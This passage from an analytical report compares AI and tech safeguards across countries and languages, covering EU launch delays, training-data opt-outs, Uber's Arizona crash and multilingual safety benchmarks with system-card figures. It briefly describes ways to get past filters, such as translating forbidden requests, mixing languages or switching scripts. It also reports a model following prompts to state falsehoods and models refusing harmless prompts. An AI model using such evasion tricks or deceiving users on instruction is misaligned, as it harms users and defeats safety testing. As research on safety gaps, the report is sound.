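It is hard to say how much of a loss that is. Christakis cites research arguing that health advice can be harmful if it ignores a patient's medicines or allergies. If that is right, connecting medical records would make ChatGPT safer. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 68% of doctors were comfortable with patients using AI for medication questions, but 49% opposed patients using it to interpret pathology results. OpenAI says physicians tested the product extensively before release and that its newer models score better on its health benchmarks. Those tests measure the quality of answers, not whether users end up healthier, which the Nairobi clinic study did try to measure.

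Withholding ChatGPT Health also doesn't protect Europeans from bad medical advice, because ordinary ChatGPT answers health questions in Germany too. The day before the July launch, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him not to see a doctor and that he nearly died as a result (Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany*).

### A safeguard that reached Europe late

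OpenAI launched ChatGPT's age prediction outside the EU in January and promised that it would reach the EU within weeks, but it took months to arrive. On 21 April, OpenAI staff told European child-safety organisations that it was not yet available in the EU, as Better Internet for Kids recorded. In May, OpenAI was still promising it "soon" in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026).

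OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a European starting date for age prediction, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for April to August don't mention one. On 18 August the company began a global rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, a version that under-18s get automatically if they state their age or if age prediction identifies them. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to finish the rollout within two weeks. By November, OpenAI's help page on age prediction listed no excluded region and explained that Italians who verify their age are exempt from the prediction, which implies that the system ran in Italy. Age prediction therefore reached at least part of the EU between May and November, most likely with ChatGPT for Teens in late August. The delay was more than three months and probably about seven.

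In the meantime, European teenagers who gave their real age still got the teenage settings, and parents could link their accounts to their children's. The gap affected teenagers who had claimed to be adults.

OpenAI didn't name the "regional requirements" that caused the delay. Data protection law is an obvious candidate, because age prediction analyses users' behaviour. But OpenAI listed only the EU as late, and the UK has kept very similar data protection rules. If British users did get the system in January, the GDPR can't fully explain the delay.

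Either way, the delay fits poorly with the double-standard view, which predicts that the strictest market will get safeguards first. It supports the access view, because strict rules can delay protective features as easily as risky ones.

Many European delays are much shorter. Computer History records what people do in apps and on websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it. It launched on 13 August 2026, but not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI says it reached Pro subscribers there a week later, which is hardly long enough for users elsewhere to have served as test subjects.

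### Who could refuse to train the models

AI companies have also treated countries differently when collecting training data. In these cases, the safeguard is a way for users to refuse collection, or a pause while a regulator examines the plan.

| Company | Where a regulator intervened | What users elsewhere got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. It returned in April with a form for Europeans to object to training | A switch to keep new chats out of training, introduced worldwide that April |
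| Meta | EU and UK: paused in June 2024, then went ahead with an objection form, in the UK from late 2024 and in the EU from May 2025. Brazil: stopped in July 2024 on the regulator's orders, allowed to resume in August with an easier opt-out | Americans and Australians had no equivalent way to keep their public posts out |
| X | EU: agreed in August 2024 to stop using posts collected since May, after the Irish regulator went to court | A switch to opt out, with training on by default |
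| LinkedIn | UK: paused in September 2024. It had not started in the EU. It began in both in November 2025, with an opt-out | A switch to opt out, with training on by default |

Meta's case is the best evidence for a double standard. At an Australian Senate hearing in September 2024, the company's privacy policy director confirmed that Meta had used Australian adults' public posts from as far back as 2007. She attributed the European opt-out to Europe's laws. Differences in language or revenue don't explain why British users could opt out and Australians couldn't. Australians could make their posts private, but that meant giving up a public account.

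The other three companies gave an opt-out switch to users almost everywhere. Companies lose little by offering a switch that few people use, so this fits the rule for when to build one version. Such gaps between markets can also be temporary, as with LinkedIn. European regulators delayed its AI training on Europeans' data by about a year, after which they got much the same arrangement as Americans, with training on by default and an opt-out for those who look for it.

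Training data also lets people in one country benefit while people in another carry the burden. Once Meta has trained a model partly on posts that Australians had no chance to withhold, it can offer the same model to users in Ireland.

Brazil is a direct test of the access view. After the regulator's order, Meta switched off its existing generative AI tools there. It launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and several other countries on 23 July 2024, but Brazilians got it eleven weeks later, on 9 October. By then they also had a simpler way to refuse the use of their data for training, and Meta had agreed not to use the data of under-18s for the time being. The order did disadvantage Brazilians, as the access view holds, but only through a short wait for an assistant that few people urgently needed. A country with far fewer users might have waited longer.

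### Uber in Arizona

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. The permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. Holders had to report crashes and publish how often a human took over from the software. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel and watched the road. A week later, California cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and Uber sent them by truck to Arizona. Arizona didn't require a special permit or such reports, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company.

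On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

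Uber had also removed two safeguards that might have saved her. It had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and in late 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

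The choice of state probably mattered less than that last finding suggests. Uber got a California permit in March 2017, and the permit didn't require a second operator or a government check of the software, so Uber could have run a similar test there. A serious accident also happened under California's rules in October 2023, when a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco.

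California's rules, however, would have made Uber's difficulties easier to see. After the crash, the *New York Times* reported, citing internal documents, that Uber's cars in Arizona had struggled to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but a gap that large would have given officials a reason to ask questions. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit, before testing, a plan for dealing with crash risks and inattentive operators. That requirement would address what went wrong more directly than anything in California's permit.

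Arizona's approach gave its residents earlier access to driverless taxis. Waymo opened its service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, more than three years before it opened to everyone in San Francisco, although Phoenix's wide, dry streets also make it an easier place to start. But Herzberg was not a passenger, and nobody had asked her to accept the risk in return for this benefit. The benefit also didn't depend on Uber leaving out safeguards. A second operator would have cost Uber one more wage per test car, and requiring one during testing would not necessarily have kept driverless taxis out of Phoenix.

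## The same model in different languages

A chatbot user can lose protection just by switching from English to Yoruba, even if nobody at the company made a decision about Nigeria. This is uneven performance across languages rather than a separate version for a particular market. Uber, by contrast, had to truck its cars across a state line to find lighter rules.

Researchers usually compare a model's safeguards across languages by sending it the same harmful requests in each one. The harmless response rate is the share of answers that give no help with the harm. The refusal rate is narrower because it counts only answers in which the model declines the request. If a model misreads a Yoruba question about poison and replies with gardening advice, its response is harmless but is not a refusal.

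### Why safeguards weaken outside English

One cause is the shortage of safety training data outside English. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) presents a new safety dataset for Hausa, one of West Africa's most widely spoken languages. People have checked only 3,000 of its 10,000 examples, and the rest were translated by software.

Poor understanding of the language explains only part of the problem. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal activity in 23 languages. This activity showed whether a request was harmful far more accurately than chance, even in languages where the model seldom refused. But the signal was weaker in low-resource languages, so a model may register that a request is harmful, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. If so, developers might be able to fix part of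 the problem without first teaching the model much more of the language.

Earlier work that the Hausa researchers cite found that filters trained mainly on English also miss harmful requests in languages with little digital text.

Developers can translate their English examples, but translation introduces mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint government exercise for which Canadian testers prepared requests in Cantonese. The translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to edit the results heavily.

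Some harms are also hard to recognise without local knowledge. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in South Asian languages, and some of its least consistent results came from prompts about caste stereotypes, gender discrimination and election rumours.

A model can also treat speakers unequally by refusing harmless prompts more often in some languages. *IndicSafe* found that one small model, Mistral 7B, refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. The problem is much smaller in commercial models. *HealMed* (2026) tested four of them on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with 0.44% overall. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

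### 1.9 million answers in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model received 315 requests from a set of harmful prompts called MultiJail, each in ten languages. The researchers ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations, and asked every question ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, about 1.9 million of them. An answer counted as safe if it was a refusal or gave only general information that nobody could act on.

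A harmful answer in Swahili could have several causes, and a plain average mixes them together. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from school testing, where examiners need to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their statistical model has four main quantities:

- **Robustness:** how well the AI model resists harmful requests in general.
- **Request difficulty:** how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
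- **Language difficulty:** how much harder requests in general become in another language.
- **Specific gap:** how much harder one request becomes in one language, beyond what the other three would predict.

In simplified form, the chance of a safe answer depends on

**robustness − request difficulty − language difficulty − specific gap**

A standard curve converts the result into a probability, with zero meaning 50%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a robustness of 1 and a request has a difficulty of −1, which makes it fairly easy to refuse. The result is 2, or an 88% chance of a safe answer in English. If Swahili adds a language difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If this request also has a specific gap of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 38%.

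English is the baseline, so its language difficulty and specific gaps are zero. The method counts a decline as language difficulty if nearly all requests get worse answers in Swahili by a similar amount, and as a specific gap if the answer to one request gets much worse while the others hardly change. The full version also lets each AI model have its own strengths and weaknesses by language, and gives more weight to requests that separate safe models from unsafe ones.

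Zhang and colleagues tested how well different kinds of information predict whether an answer is safe, though they don't rank the four quantities. On this test, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.53 |
| AI model | 0.70 |
| AI model and language | 0.71 |
| Request and language | 0.89 |
| Everything except the specific gap | 0.89 |
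| Everything | 0.94 |

The request probably matters most. The request and language together score 0.89, and language alone predicts almost nothing, so the request must account for most of that score. The AI model is the next most important, and the specific gap adds a modest 0.05. The low score for language can't be explained by some models being worse in English and others worse in Swahili, because adding language as a predictor alongside the AI model raises the score by only 0.01.

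Zhang and colleagues also hid one language at a time and predicted the answers in it from those in the other nine. The score was still 0.875. The question a Bengali speaker asks and the model they use are better predictors of whether they will get a dangerous answer than the fact that they wrote in Bengali.

### Models that were worst in English

OpenAI's models showed the expected pattern, often with their lowest harmless response rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five.

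Grok's responses were harmless 78% of the time in English and 88% of the time in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of this gap. Another model checked Grok's answers in four languages for signs that Grok hadn't understood the question, and found them in about 2% of cases. Leaving those answers out hardly changed the results. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 requests and answers from the configurations that were worst in English. They found cases where a model gave detailed help in English but briefly refused the same request in a low-resource language.

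They don't know why this happens. One possible explanation is that the requests work better in English because people wrote them in English. But 22 of 53 configurations were also worst in English on a second set of requests. The result for Grok fits what testers found after the image scandal, when its safeguards were weak for English speakers in both Britain and the United States.

English also had the lowest average harmless response rate across the whole dataset. This is weak evidence about models in general, because more than a quarter of the configurations were Grok's, and those had by far the worst results. Claude's configurations had harmless response rates of 95.6% to 97.7% across all ten languages, while Grok's ranged from 71.9% to 94.7%.

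Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, so the same request was more likely to get a refusal one time and help the next. Gaps on specific requests were more common too. After allowing for the model's general robustness, 44% of the requests the researchers compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

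Some of the largest gaps came from translation errors in the test. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. In another question, "drugs" was translated as "medicine". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translations and found noticeable problems in 11%. But overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in specific gaps.

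The native speakers also looked at 30 requests that had large gaps despite perfect translations. They saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. For example, a model working in Bengali may not treat a request for an American's Social Security number as dangerous. The sample is too small to show how often culture is the cause.

### The joint government test

Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran a joint test in 2025, led by Singapore's AI safety institute. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The ten languages tested were English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Telugu and Swahili.

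The tests covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and the results were anonymised as Model A and Model B. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. People made the final judgement on whether each answer was acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Other languages mostly did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10–15% of it. Japanese and Mandarin were among those that did worse, so the gap wasn't limited to small languages. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override instructions, and at least one of them gave acceptable answers to these prompts only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8% for Model A and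 14% for Model B.

An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so these figures don't measure safety alone. Testers saw more nonsense and invented facts in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One answer to a Telugu question about a Japanese man's family ended up describing where Reese Witherspoon was born, which is useless but unlikely to hurt anybody.

In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. For Kiswahili speakers, which of the two models they use could therefore matter more than whether they use it in Kiswahili or English.

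### Small models in African languages

The worst results come from small open-weight models. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. All four models are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

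They mainly measured each model's internal activity rather than its answers. They recorded this activity as the model finished reading harmful and safe prompts in English, and took the average difference between the two, which earlier research has linked to refusal. They then did the same in the other languages and calculated how much of the English difference was present. A result of 100% would mean that all of it was present, and a negative result would mean that the activity had moved in the opposite direction.

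In nearly every case, the models retained less than 10% of the English signal. Qwen2.5 retained about 1% for literal translations into Hausa. The exception was Llama, which retained 27% in Swahili, but Mistral's figure for Swahili was −7%, so the result depends on the model as well as the language.

Native speakers also rewrote the translated requests the way people in their communities would phrase them. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was about 1% for both the translations and the rewrites, so local idiom does not explain the models' failures.

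The 1% figure may leave out refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language, and many answers in the other 99% were too broken to help anyone. AfriqueQwen put Bible verses into its Twi answers, and Qwen2.5 garbled the Amharic script. But Mistral complied with one harmful request in fluent Swahili.

Oppong and colleagues note that models of this size have had no specific safety training in African languages, so their failures are not very surprising. The failures still matter because small models are cheap to run, so a deployer with little money could build a Hausa homework app on one and wrongly assume that its English safeguards also work in Hausa.

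Large models can also have weaker safeguards in some languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused many of the English prompts and none of the Yoruba ones. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, understood all three languages well and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them, so a developer can achieve both comprehension and safety in these languages.

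### Who grades the answers?

Nobody can read 1.9 million answers, so researchers usually have another AI model grade them. In the joint government test, people who checked the automated grades often disagreed with them.

| Language | Share of grades on which people and the AI grader disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
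| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Most often, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model mentioned possible legal problems and explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted this because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. Grading mistakes like this make a model look safer than it is.

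The human grades have limits too. Different people graded different languages, most languages had few reviewers, and the Japanese reviewers may just have been stricter than the Kenyan ones. The right answer can also depend on local law. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, which made one prompt about copying them harmless there.

Zhang and colleagues report much better agreement. Two of them checked 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97%. But they relied on Google Translate for answers that weren't in English, Chinese, Thai or Bengali. This makes the check weakest for languages such as Javanese, where translation software is more likely to make mistakes. The three AI graders that Zhang and colleagues compared also disagreed about twice as often on Javanese answers as on Italian ones.

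The choice of grader can change a model's score by more than many of the differences between languages. GPT-4o mini's harmless response rate was 93.4% when GPT-5.2 graded the answers and 90.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a standard grader found few refusals of unsafe requests in most of the ten African languages covered, and more in English. The researchers' own grader found more refusals in the African languages than the standard grader did, possibly because it could process long answers in full.

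Oppong and colleagues measured models' internal activity partly because they considered AI graders unreliable in these languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali, and a native-speaking author checked a sample of the automated grades. The uncertainty also affects comparisons between companies. In *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), Migone found across 79 languages that safety in English didn't transfer reliably, but nine of ten models changed rank depending on how he calculated the score.

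### Why Anthropic's results look so different

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, reports nearly the same rate of harmless responses in every language tested, from 99.11% in English to 99.87% in Arabic. That is about nine harmful answers per thousand requests in English and one in Arabic.

Claude also refused harmless requests on sensitive topics more often in Arabic (1.09%) than in English (0.37%). Hindi had the second-highest rate on both measures, so the model may be a little more cautious in these two languages.

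These results don't contradict the African studies, because almost everything about the tests was different.

| Source | Languages | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | English, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Hindi, Korean, Russian | Claude Opus 4.6 | Harmless response rates of 99.1% to 99.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | English and nine others, including Swahili and Javanese | 16 commercial models, many of them small | Some models worst in English, others in low-resource languages |
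| Vij and colleagues | English and nine others, including Kiswahili and Telugu | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Other languages slightly worse than English |
| Oppong and colleagues | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Four models with 7–8 billion parameters | Little of the English refusal signal present |

Anthropic tested seven major languages, all with plenty of digital text. Opus 4.6 was also far more capable than the models Oppong and colleagues used. Anthropic calls its test nearly saturated, meaning that recent models score so high that the results barely distinguish them. Anthropic made a harder version with less obvious requests, but ran it only in English, where Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%.

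Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both Anthropic's test and Zhang's. Its harmless response rate was 98.7% in Anthropic's test and about 96% in Zhang's, so it gave harmful answers roughly three times as often in Zhang's. Swahili and Javanese may account for some of the difference, but so may differences in the requests, settings and grader.

The small gaps in Anthropic's results are therefore believable for a leading model answering plain requests in a major language. The results aren't evidence about Hausa, and other companies' products may do worse. *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that a test of 800 responses from four major AI platforms found much weaker safeguards in Persian than in English.

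### Has safety kept up with language skills?

Models have quickly become better at small languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has a table of how well Claude answers exam questions on many subjects in 15 languages, with each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The figures below are from the table as it stood in October 2025 and from the November 2026 version.

| Language | Claude Opus 4 (2025 table) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2025 table) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 table) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026 table) |
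|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The gap between Yoruba and English shrank from 21 percentage points to 1.5 in the best model listed. Anthropic switched to a different translated set of questions between the two versions, so some of the change may come from the test. But the test alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement across so many languages.

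The smaller model, Haiku, still loses 13 points in Yoruba. Deployers often choose small models to save money, so a Yoruba speaker using a cheap app may get a much less capable model than the headline figure indicates.

Exam scores don't measure safety, and the evidence that safety has followed the same trend is strongest for the major languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had a harmless response rate of 98.6% in English and 97.1% in Korean. Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher rate in Korean than in English. GPT-5.4 refused fewer medical questions than GPT-4o in a test that included Swahili and Zulu, which suggests a similar improvement in unnecessary refusals.

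Greater ability doesn't guarantee greater safety, even within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that they outperformed their predecessors on most tests of ability. But the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved its behaviour, but deployers who build on the model have to write their own instructions.

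Better understanding of a low-resource language could make a model more dangerous for a while. A model that barely knows Yoruba can't give a Yoruba speaker much useful help with a poison, even if it complies. Once it becomes fluent, safety depends on its refusals. AfriqueQwen is a warning because it understood Hausa and Swahili better than Twi or Amharic but often complied with harmful requests even in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results in Yoruba are more encouraging. A fair test of today's models would give Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 the same harmful requests in English and Yoruba, and have Yoruba speakers grade the answers.

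## What developers test and publish before release

Anthropic already tests each new Claude model with harmful requests in seven languages, though not in Yoruba, and publishes the results in a system card. It is hard to work out what those results mean for a user in Lagos.

### One card up close

Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It had tested the model with single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The requests covered 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, targeted violence and disordered eating. Anthropic judged them mainly by its own usage policy rather than by any country's law.

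The company tested the model through the programming interface with no system prompt, which is roughly how a deployer receives it before adding anything. It also tested the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, with a nearly final version of the site's own system prompt. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the interface and 99.53% on claude.ai. Out of a thousand harmful requests, it would therefore give some help with about 53 through the interface and about five on claude.ai.

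Most of those 53 answers are probably not very dangerous. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use but contained practical details. In one, the model wouldn't name a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer, as a drugs charity might. The tests also left out the monitoring that Anthropic runs on its live products, so real users may be better protected in both settings.

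The stricter setting caused few unnecessary refusals. On claude.ai the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, and through the interface it refused none.

Anthropic also tests its models in long conversations, in which another AI model plays a user who gradually steers the discussion towards something harmful. The table shows the harmless response rate for single requests, and the share of conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

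| Model | Single requests, interface | Single requests, claude.ai | Self-harm conversations, interface | Self-harm conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 58% | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 63% | 90% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 69% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 60% | 94% |

The self-harm figures have margins of error as wide as 14 points, so they don't show which model is best. But every model did much better with Anthropic's system prompt than without it.

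Fable 5 and its successor did equally well on claude.ai, but through the interface the share of harmful answers rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. A deployer who moved to the newer model and relied on its training alone therefore got a less safe product. Because safety can change between versions, the figures for Fable 5.1 may not apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

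### How a pooled figure can hide a weak language

The 94.67% is a single figure for all seven languages. Suppose each language supplied the same number of requests and six of them scored 97%. The seventh would then have scored

**7 × 94.67 − 6 × 97 = 80.7%**

Speakers of that language would get help with 19 of every 100 harmful requests, compared with three for speakers of the other six. The pooled figure would be the same if all seven languages had scored 94.67%.

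A high pooled figure leaves less room for this. If a language supplied a share *s* of the requests, its score can't be lower than

**100 − (100 − pooled score) ÷ s**

Anthropic doesn't say what share of the requests was in each of the seven languages. If the shares were equal, the lowest-scoring language could have scored as low as 62.7% through the interface but no lower than 96.7% on claude.ai. The claude.ai figure is fairly reassuring for all seven languages, provided the shares were roughly equal. But if only 5% of the requests were in Hindi, its score on claude.ai could be as low as 90.6%.

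A pooled score can also obscure a failure in one combination of language and topic. Sixteen policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. If all were the same size, a model that helped with every Korean request about illegal substances would lose only 0.9 points on the pooled score. This is the more realistic worry, since Zhang and colleagues found that language alone predicts very little about whether an answer is safe, while models can fail badly on particular requests in particular languages.

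Fable 5.1 is unlikely to have done much worse in any one of these seven languages than in the others. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a separate figure for each language, and all seven were within a point of each other. But Opus 4.6 is a different model and was tested on an older version of the test. Anthropic could remove the doubt about Fable 5.1 by publishing a figure for each language instead of a single figure for all seven.

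Languages outside the seven are a bigger gap.

| What Anthropic measured | Languages | How it reported the results |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, Fable 5.1 | Seven | One figure for all languages |
| Single harmful requests, Opus 4.6 | The same seven | One figure per language |
| Long conversations, Fable 5.1 | None named | One figure per type of harm |
| Exam questions, several models | 15, including Swahili and Yoruba | One figure per language |

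Of these tests, only the exam is known to include Yoruba, though the Fable 5.1 card warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

Anthropic doesn't mention any country in its results for harmful requests. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also describes a recognisably American test of political even-handedness. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a question about healthcare written from a Democratic and then a Republican point of view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the interface. This score is useful to American voters, but a Nigerian voter can't infer much from it about how Claude treats Nigeria's parties.

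All this concerns one company. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers choose their own tests, so their users may get better or worse coverage.

### When a local company builds the product

Anthropic writes the system prompt for claude.ai, but deployers write their own for products built on Claude, such as a bank's assistant or a school's tutor. Anthropic encourages deployers to include safeguards in these prompts, partly because of its child-safety results. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time through the interface and 100% of the time on claude.ai. Anthropic's usage policy requires business customers to add safeguards if their products serve minors.

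Start-ups in Texas and Nairobi receive the same bare model, but safeguards would still differ between countries if people in some of them mostly use AI through local apps and the companies behind those apps spend less on safety.

Claude could help with harmful requests more often in one country than in another even if Anthropic gave both the same model and neither government did anything. For example, people in two countries might send the same harmful requests, with 80% going to claude.ai and 20% to apps with no safety instructions in the first country, and the reverse in the second. Using the rates for Fable 5.1, Claude would help with 1.4% of the requests in the first country and 4.4% in the second, which is about three times as many.

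A deployer can probably close much of this gap with little effort by adding safety instructions to the system prompt. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. But the published figures cover seven languages, so a deployer in Dar es Salaam has to test for itself whether such instructions work as well in Swahili.

Deployers can also make a model less honest. Fable 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to state something false, if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. A shop that wants its chatbot to exaggerate may therefore succeed more often with this model.

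Users depend less on the deployer when the developer trains safeguards into the model itself. An encouraging example is Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model of the kind often used in cheap apps. Anthropic tested it through the interface and on claude.ai with 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information on how to vote, and it handled all of them safely in both settings. In long conversations about elections, it behaved appropriately 99% of the time through the interface and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. On this topic, at least, a local app that uses the model gets Anthropic's protection even if the deployer adds no safeguards.

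### Documents for California and Brussels

Anthropic has one compliance framework for several laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework sets out how the company assesses and reduces the gravest risks. Anthropic also follows the AI Act's Code of Practice, and an Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of Claude in the European Economic Area. But the harmful-request results in the Fable 5.1 card aren't broken down by market.

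That is what the single-product view predicts. Under the framework, outside testers also examine versions of the model with and without its safety training, and their findings influence the decision to launch. The two laws only partly explain this outside testing, because Anthropic was already doing it before either law applied.

Regulators in California and the EU can get safety information that the public can't. SB 53 exempts incident reports sent to California's emergency office from public-records requests. Under the EU's Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before release but may publish only a summary. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is redacted.

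Even a detailed public document can leave unexplained how a developer decided on a model's risk category. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's latest model. He agrees with Anthropic that the model doesn't belong in the company's higher risk category for biological weapons, but complains that readers can't tell what result would have put it there. A foreign regulator could therefore read every number in the card without learning how close the model came to that category.

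### The industry's own admission

Tests for the gravest risks cover fewer languages than tests for everyday harms. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hacking. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum acknowledges that safety training rarely extends beyond English, and then only to a few languages with plenty of digital text. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and public tests for CBRN and hacking risks are especially concentrated in English.

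Companies have a selfish reason to fix this, because an attacker can write in any language, and an attack in Hausa could harm people who don't speak it. The Forum describes people translating a forbidden request into a language where training is weakest, mixing languages within a prompt, or writing a language in another alphabet to get past a filter.

The Forum also points out that the same answer can be more dangerous in one country than in another. Where a government doesn't control access to biological materials, advice that seems harmless elsewhere might be all an attacker still needs. Identical safeguards could therefore leave people at greater risk in markets where laboratories, rather than AI, are less regulated.

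The Forum recommends sorting languages into tiers, with full testing for some, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for the rest. Facebook ranked countries in a similar way, partly by market size. The Forum's criteria include the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and the activity of dangerous groups, but not revenue. Leaving out revenue makes this fairer than Facebook's ranking, but ranking languages by the threat from attackers could still neglect harms to ordinary speakers, such as bad answers about self-harm.

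Developers face obstacles besides money when they test in other languages. Someone who grades a Farsi answer about nerve agents needs to know both Farsi and chemistry, and few people do. American export controls may restrict which foreigners can see the test questions. Sending the questions to a translation service is also risky, because they can contain dangerous details.

The Forum doesn't know whether safeguards fail outside English because of the model, the filters around it or both, and advises developers to test the model and filters separately. Anthropic's harmful-request results don't show which is responsible in its own products, because Anthropic ran the tests without live monitoring in both settings.

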